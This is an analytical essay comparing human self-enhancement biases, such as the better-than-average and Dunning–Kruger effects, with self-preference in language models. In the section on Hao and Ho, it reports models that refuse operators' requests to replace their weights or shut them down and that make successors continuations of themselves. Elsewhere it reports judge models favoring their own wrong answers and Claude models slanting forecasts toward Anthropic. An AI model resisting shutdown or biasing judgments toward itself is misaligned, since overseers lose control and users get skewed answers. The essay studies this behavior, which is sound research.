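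If people are rational, their estimates of the probability that they are in the top third must average one third, so fewer than two thirds of them can think they are more likely than not to be there. But almost everyone can rationally think they are more likely than not to be above the median, as long as most put the probability only slightly above 50% and the few others put it much lower. Asking people only whether they are above the median therefore reveals very little about whether their beliefs are rational.

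The example shows that a harmless explanation is possible, but not that real drivers think this way. It also assumes that people have a record that gives evidence of their skill. Many of the largest better-than-average effects concern personality traits, where it is less clear what evidence would correspond to an accident.

### Regression to the mean and the Dunning–Kruger effect

Statistical explanations have been especially prominent in the debate over the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the people who do worst at a task overestimate themselves the most. In a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, the bottom quarter on a test of logical reasoning averaged around the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 68th. The top quarter underestimated their standing, though by less. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging one's work often takes the same skill as doing it. Someone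 who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and also fail to notice that they are bad. Critics call this the dual-burden account.

However, test scores depend partly on luck. Someone who happens to get several questions on topics she never studied will score below her usual level, and if she estimates her usual level correctly, she will seem to overestimate herself. The lowest-scoring group contains many such people, and the highest-scoring group contains many who got lucky. If everyone took another test, both groups would tend to score closer to the average. This is regression to the mean, and it can produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern when researchers use the same score to sort people by skill and to calculate their errors.

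Krueger and Mueller, in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002), argued that regression to the mean and a general tendency to rate oneself above average are enough to explain why low scorers misjudge their own performance more than high scorers do. In their replication, low scorers no longer did so once the analysis removed either factor. Researchers can control for luck by measuring skill on one set of questions and errors in self-assessment on another. This usually makes the effect smaller but doesn't always remove it.

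Even without luck, people who know little about their own rank could produce the pattern. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average is about the 12th percentile, will overestimate themselves by about 53 points, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by about 23. The errors differ in size even though everyone in this example equally lacks insight into their own rank. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point out that errors at the ends of the scale can go in only one direction, so a person with the lowest possible score can only overestimate it.

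*Skill and Self-Knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the dual-burden account more directly. In the study, 151 students and graduates solved 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then 90 more on which they also rated their confidence in each answer. Poor performers' confidence ratings contained less information about which answers were right, because these participants had less information about the puzzles to begin with. They used what they had about as efficiently as good performers did, and they were appropriately less confident. Differences in insight contributed almost nothing to the Dunning–Kruger pattern, which came overwhelmingly from the scores themselves.

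Other researchers still defend the Dunning-Kruger effect. An article in The Psychologist points out that it has been found in groups including medical residents, gun owners and tournament chess players. In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) combined 18 ability tests that a British birth cohort took between the ages of 5 and 16, so that luck on any one test mattered less. They found that less able people's opinions of their own ability matched the test results less closely. This is evidence that less able people know their own ability less well, but it doesn't mean that they all overestimate it. Men tended to overestimate their ability relative to women, who tended to underestimate theirs.

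In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026) report that among 383 undergraduates, low performers on an English test were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. McIntosh and colleagues had found lower confidence among poor performers, so the result may depend on the task. People may feel surer of a wrong answer when they misunderstand a grammar rule than when they guess at a puzzle.

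The newest reanalysis, Dawson and de Meza's *Talking the Talk, Not Walking the Walk*, used data from thousands of participants and allowed for randomness in both their scores and their predictions. It found that most people are overconfident and that the most able tend to be the most overconfident, according to the University of Bath's *New Research Turns the Dunning-Kruger Effect on Its Head*. Dawson and de Meza suggest that people may become overconfident through trying to signal abilities that others can't see, and that able people have the most to gain from this. If so, correcting the statistics removes the apparent extra overconfidence of less able people but leaves a general bias, which is explained partly by a motive.

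### Experiments that rule out rational updating

Benoît and Dubra's argument also suggests a way to detect whether people really overrate themselves. An experimenter can ask people how likely they are to fall in each part of the group, instead of asking for their rank, and check whether the average probabilities match each part's actual share. Merkle and Weber ran a similar test in *True Overconfidence* (2011). The participants' beliefs were more favorable than rational updating allows, and Merkle and Weber concluded that much of the better-than-average effect is a real bias.

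Benoît and Dubra then tested the question with Don Moore, using bets. Participants in such experiments choose whether to win a prize by placing in, say, the top half or by a random draw with known odds. Someone who bets on herself rather than take a 60% chance presumably thinks her own chance is at least 60%. At most five sixths of a rational group could make that choice, because the average chance of being in the top half is 50%. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2015), the three researchers found that people overplaced themselves on easy quizzes more than a rational group with a good understanding of the quizzes would.

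This result is more of a problem for the view that people are perfectly rational than for the informational account as a whole. People may not have understood the quizzes well. If they underestimated how well others would do on an easy quiz, they would overplace themselves without wanting to. Moore and Small's theory predicts this mistake.

The bets may also exaggerate people's confidence, since some people prefer betting on their own skill to betting on chance. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* attributes at least 68% of what would usually count as overconfidence to willful overreporting rather than to what people believe. The bets that Zell and colleagues took as a sign of sincere self-regard are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

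The best reply from the motivational side is that people sometimes favor themselves even when they know more about others than about themselves. In the weight-guessing experiment, the theory predicted that students who learned only the average score would place themselves below others on the easy version and above them on the hard one. They placed themselves higher on both, guessing 8.38 for themselves and 7.90 for others on the easy version, and 3.31 and 2.85 on the hard one. The gap was about half a point each time, so difficulty had almost no effect on it. Moore and Small accept that a self-enhancement motive probably played a part here, and they think it has the most influence when people know how others did but not how they did themselves.

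Unequal information also can't explain why people rated themselves above an average that was secretly their own earlier rating, and it doesn't easily explain why failing a word test changed students' views about what makes a marriage last. These results suggest that information and expectations explain much of human self-favoring, but not all of it.

### Whether any experiment can separate the two accounts

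In *Attribution Bias* (1982), Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that psychologists couldn't settle this dispute by experiment, at least as the two sides had stated their theories. Both theories were loose enough to explain almost any result. Suppose people make more excuses after failing an important exam than an unimportant one. Either greater hurt or greater surprise could explain the difference. If a new experiment holds expectations constant and the difference remains, an informational theorist can suggest that important exams make people search their memories more thoroughly. If the difference disappears, a motivational theorist can suggest that people were afraid of sounding defensive.

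Tetlock and Levi recommended developing precise models of how people explain events before testing the theories against each other. Anderson and Slusher (1986) took this advice. They proposed that a motive affects which knowledge people draw on when they think about a success or failure, and that people then base their explanation on that knowledge. In three experiments, they found that a popular method of getting people's egos involved in a task changes which knowledge people draw on. Experimenters who use that method to strengthen a wish may therefore also change what people are thinking about. Kunda's theory, in which people's wishes influence their search for evidence, has the same implication, and the motivational and informational accounts can both be true of a single excuse.

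Tetlock and Levi's argument has held up better in some areas than in others. It no longer applies to the claim that people update rationally, because Benoît and Dubra made that claim precise enough to test, and the claim seems to have failed in some experiments. Moore and Small's theory could also have been shown wrong, because it predicted that feedback would reverse the usual pattern. That prediction was mostly right, and Moore and Small could measure the error where it was wrong.

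But showing that people aren't fully rational doesn't show that they are flattering themselves. They might misjudge how hard a task is for others, or call themselves above average out of habit, without any wish at the time to think well of themselves. Tetlock and Levi's argument therefore still applies, and experiments like the word test are probably the best way to address it. Failure might, however, increase the bias just by turning people's attention to themselves. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to turn people's attention to themselves without threatening them, and see whether the bias still grew.

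### If the human bias is partly statistical

A statistical explanation of AI self-preference would invalidate the analogy with people only if the human bias had a different kind of cause. If people often favor themselves because of noisy scores and incomplete information, a judge model that favors itself for the same reasons is more like them than a model with something like vanity would be.

The closest match may be between Kruger and Dunning's bad grammarian and a judge model that marks its own wrong sum correct. Both use the same faulty knowledge to produce an answer and to check it. McIntosh and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't explain why weak performers rate themselves so highly overall, but they found that weak performers have less information about which of their answers are wrong, which is also true of the judge model.

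Measurement artifacts can also carry over from human studies to AI studies. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) measures a model's overconfidence by subtracting its actual performance from its perceived performance, then tests whether the difference is larger where performance is low. Studies of people have used the same kind of difference. If a model does badly on a set of programming problems partly by chance, it will appear more overconfident, just as an unlucky student does. Measuring skill on a separate set of problems would help in both cases.

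Still, the human and AI biases could have different statistical causes. Moore and Small's explanation requires people to know more about their own performance than about anyone else's, but a model comparing two unlabeled résumé summaries can read both in full. Benoît and Dubra's explanation requires drivers to have a record of their own driving, and a judge model may have no record of its past work. If unequal information caused a model's self-preference, the model should rank itself below others on hard tasks, as people do, whereas if familiarity caused it, the model should still favor text it finds familiar on those tasks.

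## The view that language models link their own identity with good

Lehr and colleagues argue that many language models represent themselves and associate that representation with good. Familiar text or unequal information could also make a model favor itself, but neither requires the model to represent itself. The researchers ran 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight models, and never asked a model to judge its own writing, so a preference for its own style can't explain their results.

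### Pairing words with names

In most of the experiments, the researchers gave a model a list of words and two names, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. In one version the names were GPT and Gemini, and the sixteen words included "love," "smart," "war" and "failure." In its most common reply, GPT-4o wrote GPT after all eight pleasant words and Gemini after all eight unpleasant ones.

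A reply's score is the share of words the model paired in its own favor, by giving itself a pleasant word or its rival an unpleasant one. A model with no preference should average 0.50. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o scored 0.90 against Claude and 0.98 against Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 also favored themselves on their own websites, with scores between 0.87 and 0.97.

Lehr and colleagues then repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and the preference disappeared. GPT-4o scored 0.51 against Claude and 0.53 against Gemini, and neither score differed significantly from chance.

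The likely reason is that the website adds hidden instructions to each conversation, which apparently begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. Without these instructions, GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself correctly. When the researchers asked it through the programming interface which version of Claude it was, it usually answered that it was based on Claude 2.0, whereas on the website it corrected them.

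### Changing a model's identity

This confusion let the researchers assign a model an identity and see whether the preference followed, which would be hard to do with people. They added one line of instructions, such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." In other trials, the line named the rival instead. The table gives the average scores, where 0.50 again means no preference and a score near zero means the model gave the pleasant words to its rival.

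| Model tested | Compared with | Score under its true identity | Score under the rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Claude | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 | Qwen | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 | Llama | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Mistral | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | 0.91 | 0.39 |

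Every model favored itself when it had its true identity. The false identity reversed the preference in six of the eight comparisons and weakened it in the other two.

The preference also extended to the companies. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google (0.98) as ChatGPT, and Google over OpenAI (0.10) as Gemini. The results for chief executives were less consistent. Even as ChatGPT, GPT-4o favored Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman, though it favored Pichai more strongly as Gemini. Evidently, what a model has learned about a famous person also affects its preference.

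These scores measure the consistency of the preference better than its strength. When GPT-4o had no assigned identity, 120 of its 240 replies favored GPT over Claude, 118 favored Claude and 2 favored neither. The scores were spread almost as widely as possible, so most replies must have given nearly all the pleasant words to one name. GPT-4o seems to have favored one name this heavily whether or not the prompt assigned it an identity, and the assigned identity then determined which name it favored. A slight preference could determine that almost as reliably as a strong one.

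### An invented model and other controls

The instruction "You are Claude" may only evoke the good things that a model has read about Claude. To test this, Lehr and colleagues invented a model called Kingo and a company that made it, so the tested models could not have read about either. GPT-4o scored 0.92 against Kingo under its true identity, but 0.001 when it was instructed that it was Kingo. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 0.92 to 0.06 with the same change.

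Kingo was also the name in the instructions, so this control doesn't rule out priming, in which a model favors any name it has just seen. The researchers therefore tried instructions that named a model but denied the identity, such as "You are not ChatGPT." If priming explained the whole effect, these instructions should have raised the preference for GPT about as much as "You are ChatGPT" did.

They didn't come close, but the details are mixed. Two of the three wordings also told the model that it was some other major model. With these wordings, GPT-4o favored GPT less when told it wasn't ChatGPT (0.42 and 0.44) than when told it wasn't Gemini (0.77 and 0.82). Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned the same way, though only one of its two differences was significant. The third wording only told the model what it wasn't, and both models then leaned toward the name they had just seen, as would be expected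 from priming. Lehr and colleagues accept that priming may play some part, but argue that identity is usually the stronger force. Gemini 2.0 Flash also favored Gemini over GPT, with scores of at least 0.77, whenever it was told it wasn't Gemini. Either it didn't accept the denial, or it had some other reason to favor the name.

A further control added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased." Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference didn't change, and GPT-4o's score under its true identity fell only from 0.94 to 0.84. But the task leaves little room for neutrality, since it requires the model to choose a name for every word and forbids random answers. One neutral response is to refuse. GPT-4o never refused in the original experiment, but it refused 65 times under this wording and 91 times under a milder one. The scores exclude refusals, so they understate how much the instruction changed GPT-4o's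 behavior.

### Advice about candidates and software

An association between words may not affect a model's decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but didn't systematically favor men when choosing whom to hire. So they also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice in three invented scenarios. A marketing firm was considering a job candidate who admired one model and thought its rival overrated. A software company was considering a security tool built on one model, and a hospital was considering a medical chatbot. The models answered on seven-point scales, and each query showed only one version of the candidate or product.

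In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in all six tests where the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT or Claude, but in only two of the six where they correctly told it that it was Gemini. In one of the other four, it significantly favored the Claude-powered chatbot.

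The differences look tiny or large depending on the measure. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the security tool 5.74 when the tool ran on GPT and 5.62 when it ran on Gemini, a gap of 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Many of the gaps were under a quarter of a point. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, divides the gap by the standard deviation of the ratings. GPT-4o gave nearly the same rating every time, with a standard deviation of only about 0.16, so d was 0.74, which psychologists would call fairly large. If the standard deviation had been a full point, as it might be for ratings from different people, the same gap would have given a d of 0.12.

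The word-pairing results are more extreme for the same reason. One effect size (d) was below −37 because GPT-4o gave almost identical answers in all 240 trials. Asking one model 240 times is also more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning 240 people. The statistics show that these models lean a certain way on these prompts, but not that the lean is stronger than human self-regard.

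A small lean can still matter when two options are otherwise close. A randomly drawn rating of the matching option would be higher than a randomly drawn rating of the other 65.6% of the time. Instructions to be neutral hardly helped here either, lowering the figure from 66.1% to 64.9% in the six versions that the researchers repeated with those instructions.

### Association and motive

Lehr and colleagues claim that models draw on an association between self and good. They say their results don't imply that the models have sentience, agency, free will or a human sense of self.

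People can associate themselves with good without tending to overrate themselves. The East Asians in Heine and Hamamura's review didn't favor themselves on average, but they didn't differ from Westerners on tests of implicit self-esteem, the closest human counterpart to the word-pairing task. These human tests usually rely on reaction times, which language models don't have. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which adapted a test of this kind for 24 models, describes its measure as closer to a "semantic association task" than to a measure of implicit attitudes.

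If a motive links a model's identity with good, the effect should change in response to threat and reassurance, as the motivational account expects in people. None of the 72 experiments tested for this, though Lehr's earlier work on GPT-4o did vary whether the model had a free choice. The job candidate who called one model overrated was a mild threat, but that candidate also praised the other model, and no candidate was neutral. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a wish to reward praise or to punish criticism. They could also arise because a name with pleasant associations makes everything near it seem slightly better.

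### Training a model on what "I" means

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, come closer to finding something that works like a motive. They trained several versions of each of five open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave the word "I" a different meaning in each version. In one version, "I" meant the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In others, it meant a single running process, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences.

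Each version learned from 1,200 short question-and-answer exchanges that described what the model was and when that thing would cease to exist, but contained no wishes, plans or value judgments. Hao and Ho then presented hypothetical decisions. In one, an operator wants to replace the model's weights with new ones that would do the job equally well, and to delete every copy of the old ones. The operator asks the model to approve or decline.

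The table shows how much more often than the unmodified models each version refused to let the operator end what it had learned to call "I." It also shows how often each version said an identical copy running elsewhere was itself. The last two columns cover a separate proposal to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute.

| What "I" refers to | Change in refusals (percentage points) | Calls an identical copy itself | Accepts an identical copy as substitute | Accepts an unrelated model as substitute |
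|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | n/a | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the training made models more willing to give up things they had not learned to identify with, so it didn't make them more protective in general. A model that identified with its weights would usually accept being shut down if the same weights survived elsewhere, while one that identified with its running process would usually refuse. The unmodified models nearly always trained a successor to follow the operator, but versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time.

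Choosing to keep something in existence resembles having a motive more than pairing that thing with "joy" does. But the models only answered hypothetical questions, and Hao and Ho trained each version once. One of the unmodified models reached a decision in just 9 of 64 replies about its weights, so part of the baseline rests on few decisions. The experiments also measured literal self-protection, whereas the human biases concern self-regard, and someone with a very low opinion of himself may still want to live.

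The two sets of experiments fit together well. When Lehr and colleagues changed a model's name, the model favored the new name instead, and when Hao and Ho changed what "I" referred to, the models protected the new referent. Since the training exchanges didn't mention protecting anything, the models must already have had some tendency to treat whatever they are as worth keeping.

### The role-play objection

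A skeptic could say that the models were acting. An actor might praise Rome one night and Carthage the next, depending on the part. Similarly, a model that favors whichever name it is given may be predicting how a character with that name would behave.

Lehr and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. One is that a model merely playing its assigned role should have become neutral when the role included neutrality. This reply is weaker than it looks. In the word-pairing task, a model could hardly express neutrality except by refusing. In the advice scenarios, the bias was a difference of about a tenth of a point between replies to separate queries, and a model given only one version of a candidate can't detect or correct that difference. A model playing a role may also keep the role's biases after being told to be neutral.

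Their other reply is an experiment that used pronouns and similar words instead of names. The models paired pleasant and unpleasant words with either first-person words, such as "I" and "myself," or words such as "they" and "other." With no instructions, and so no assigned role, GPT-4o scored 0.999 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.78 in favor of "I." But "I" in a list of words may not refer to the model. Most of a model's training text was written by people, who used "I" to mean themselves. If pleasant words tend to appear more often with "I" than with "they," a model could learn this as a fact about English, much as it learns that "sunny" goes with "holiday." The words contrasted with "I" also included the phrase "not me," which may have sounded negative.

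GPT-4o may still be playing a role even without the instructions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, into the character users normally talk to. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on whether language models have anything like good and bad feelings, distinguishes this default role-play from the explicit kind, in which a prompt gets the model to play someone temporarily. Lehr and colleagues' controls mainly address the explicit kind.

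Whether default role-play would make the preference any less real is a philosophical question. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) credits the philosopher David Chalmers with clarifying the difference between a model that only acts a part and one that has become the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that the characters in these conversations can have their own beliefs and desires. It argues partly that attributing such states to a character predicts the conversation better than a lower-level description does, and that on some theories of mind this is enough for the character to have them. By that standard, the ChatGPT character might really prefer ChatGPT, even though the network that produces it would prefer Kingo if one line were changed.

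These models' self-love is odd because they immediately transferred it to a company that didn't exist, whereas a person's self-regard belongs to someone who was there yesterday and expects to be there tomorrow. Something like a rule, "whoever I am is good," stayed constant. It resembles Alicke's rule of thumb "I am better than average," which people may also apply without any desire to think well of themselves.

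An experimenter could test the acting explanation more directly by giving a model no identity and asking it to predict how ChatGPT would pair the words. If the predictions matched the model's pairings when it is told it is ChatGPT, acting would be enough to explain the result. If the predicted pairings were much more even, being given the identity would have an effect beyond what the model predicts for the character.

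### Where the association could come from

Lehr and colleagues suggest that the association may come from language itself, which a model learns to predict early in training. People mostly write as though they and their projects are worthwhile, and a model has to reproduce this to predict their writing. Marks and colleagues give examples of how much an assistant can still write like the humans it learned from. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies."

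Other evidence suggests that characters form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits, in one model after 0.22% of pretraining. These vectors could still steer the model's behavior after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied the pattern that sets the Assistant apart from other characters. According to Marks and colleagues, this pattern already exists before that later training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters.

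*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that an assistant can pick up attitudes from such characters even when nobody states them. The researchers trained a model on short stories in which a helpful person gives good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggests that they dislike the work. Afterwards, the assistant was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. In other experiments, it was more likely to take on the habits of characters who resembled it. If helpful, educated people in books and articles usually have a good opinion of themselves, an assistant might pick up a good opinion of itself in the same way. However, the study didn't test self-regard, and training on thousands of nearly identical stories is much more concentrated than training on ordinary text.

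Later training could also create the link directly. Companies teach their assistants a name, a maker and a pleasant manner, all of which describe the same character, so the model may learn that the character called "I" is good. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model learned from statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. A model can evidently learn to act like a character from facts about it, without any demonstrations, and this may also have happened in the experiments by Hao and Ho.

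Researchers could separate these origins by giving a model the word-pairing task before and after its assistant training. If the model already preferred "I" before that training, this would suggest that the preference came from human text. If the preference appeared only afterwards, assistant training would be the more likely source.

### Newer models

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked related questions of models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without assigning them an identity. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

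The model might have read the investment question as partly about that company, in which case the name could reasonably affect the answer. A second question avoided this by asking how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with language models. The user first quoted a post arguing that language models won't lead there, with a company's name tagged at the end. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still leaned toward Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still leaned against Google.

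These results are hard to reconcile with Lehr and colleagues' suggestion that self-preference may be universal among language models. The comparison is loose, because forecasting an industry is different from rating a product. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude models first, which may make Claude look worse than the others. But models from different companies learn from much the same human writing. If that writing were the main source of the bias, we would expect the models to be more alike than these are. The differences suggest that the bias comes more from later training, in which each company shapes its own assistant. Claude's bias may also be closer to an employee's loyalty than to self-regard. In its reasoning before some answers, Claude described itself as working for Anthropic and noted the conflict of interest.

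Repeating the identity swap on newer models may be harder. Lehr and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because they were easy to confuse. When they asked four reasoning models the same identity questions, the models named the right family in 314 of 320 replies. A single line of false instructions may not persuade such a model that it is Kingo, so researchers may have to train the identity in, as Hao and Ho did.

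## The view that AI self-preference is mostly measurement error and familiarity

A judge model can choose its own answer without associating itself with anything good. Its answer may be better, or the model may be judging badly or responding to familiar text. If these causes account for most of the self-preference researchers have reported, something like self-regard can explain at most a small part of it.

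### Judges whose own answers are better

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models are right to prefer themselves, using tasks with checkable answers. The tasks were mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+). Eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

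The models that did best on the tasks tended to prefer their own answers the most, but they also tended to be the most accurate judges. When Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest models, chose its own MATH500 answer over another and exactly one of the two was right, its choice was correct about 97% of the time.

The model did much worse when it had made a mistake. When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. This harmful self-preference was generally more common in stronger models, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

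A judge with no favoritism could produce both results. Suppose a model and an opponent disagree on 100 problems, exactly one of them is right each time, and the model is right on 96. If the model can't find the mistake in either solution, its best policy is to choose the answer it would have given. It will then be right 96 times and choose its own wrong answer the other four times, so its harmful self-preference will be 100%. The model would be reasoning well from what it knows, like a driver with a clean record who concludes that he is probably better than average.

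Real judges can improve on this policy by checking the work. Chen and colleagues found that on mathematics and facts, judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. Models trained to reason at length chose their own wrong answers least often. This fits honest error better than a wish to win, because on Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, someone who wants a particular conclusion could use the extra time to justify it better.

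Differences in answer quality can hide a preference as well as exaggerate one. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models judge answers from all four families. No model judged its own text, so the study measured preference for other models in the judge's family. When the researchers compared how each judge treated its own family and the other families, Qwen seemed to favor its family by 16 percentage points and Yi didn't seem to favor its family at all. But these scores closely tracked the quality of each family's answers (a correlation of 0.95). When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four families favored their own by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with Qwen and Yi both doing so by 7.6 points.

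### Separating favoritism from bad judging

An answer key shows when a judge was wrong to choose itself, but not why it did so. Roytburg and colleagues therefore split the bias into parts. They define it as how often a judge chooses its own answer minus how often its answer really is better:

bias = (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − b)

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. The judge chooses its own answer with average probability b when that answer is better and w when it is worse. The term before the minus sign is unearned credit, and the term after it is unrecognized merit.

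Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70% of comparisons. The judge picks its own answer in 90% of those comparisons and 50% of the rest, or 78% overall, so its apparent bias is 8 points. The formula breaks this down as 15 points for picking its own answer when it isn't better (0.30 × 0.50), minus 7 points for rejecting its own answer when it is (0.70 × 0.10).

A judge that chooses its own bad answer 50% of the time could be favoring itself, or it could be unable to tell good answers from bad ones on these questions. Roytburg and colleagues separate the two by keeping the question and the opponent's better answer, but replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer. The judge can't be favoring itself in this comparison because neither answer is its own. If it still chooses the bad answer 45% of the time, only 5 points are specific to its own answers. Since the judge's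 answer is bad in 30% of the comparisons, self-preference adds 1.5 points to the overall bias. The other 13.5 points come from errors the judge would make whoever wrote the bad answer.

They applied this baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, which covered 16 models and nine datasets. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. In 44% of the experiments, judges favored their own bad answers no more than the substitutes. The judges' votes were also about as uncertain when the bad answer was their own as when it was a substitute.

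The 89.6% figure from Roytburg and colleagues is a share of the measured preference, and they still found a statistically significant surplus in about half of the cases. A summary for general readers on the conference's website overstates the finding by saying that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

The surplus varied greatly by model and task. The table gives some of the largest and smallest results. AlpacaEval is a set of general requests like those users send to chatbots, and XSum is a set of news articles to summarize.

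| Task | Judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Surplus over substitutes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 |
| AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |
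| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| XSum | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Only two of eleven judges, both large Qwen models, had a significant surplus on MATH500, compared with seven of eleven on MMLU. All three models tested on translation and on truthfulness also had one, though in translation it was as small as 3 points. Qwen2.5-72B, the model with the 86% figure, had a surplus on mathematics, facts and code, which makes it one of the clearest exceptions to the claim that bad judging explains all self-preference. But its surplus on mathematics is based on only 20 wrong answers.

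Reasoning before the verdict, which had seemed to help, didn't reliably reduce the surplus. It lowered Llama-3.3-70B's surplus on MMLU from 23.3 points to 9.7, but Qwen2.5-14B's surplus on MATH500 rose from −2.8 to 18.4. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of results include different numbers of wrong answers (28 and 122 for Qwen2.5-14B). Still, reasoning may make a judge more accurate overall without making it fairer to other models.

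### How guessing can look like vanity

Most writing can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority verdict of a panel of three other models, called the gold judgment. It measures bias as the win rate a judge model gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those answers. The panel agreed with human raters on 74 of 100 test pairs, so it is a rough standard.

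By this measure, small models looked far more biased than large ones. When judging itself against Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel did, while Qwen2.5-14B's gap was 2.1 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models judge more fairly because they are better at following instructions and judging in general.

Roytburg and colleagues reused these data, and their baseline reverses the order.

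| Judge | Win rate it gave itself minus the panel's (points) | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Surplus over substitutes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model chose almost at random, and it picked other models' bad answers just as often as its own. A judge that chooses at random will pick its own bad answers half the time, which looks like strong self-preference when compared with a panel that almost never picks them.

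The large models have the opposite problem. The panel preferred Qwen2.5-32B's answers in about 60% of comparisons. In the other 40%, the model still chose its own answer 22% of the time, which gave it roughly 9 points of unearned credit. Its overall gap was only 2.6 points, so it must also have rejected enough of its better answers to offset most of that credit, and the overall gap concealed both errors.

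### A preference for familiar text

Even if a judge favors its own answers more than it favors substitutes, the cause needn't be self-regard. The judge might prefer its own bad answer to one from another source because its own wording is more familiar. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) made the best-known case for this explanation.

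"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Eight models judged pairs that included their own answers. The paper measured bias as how much more often a model agreed with people when they had voted for its answer than when they had voted for the other model's. GPT-4 had the largest bias, 0.520, because it agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had voted for its answer and 42.5% when they had not.

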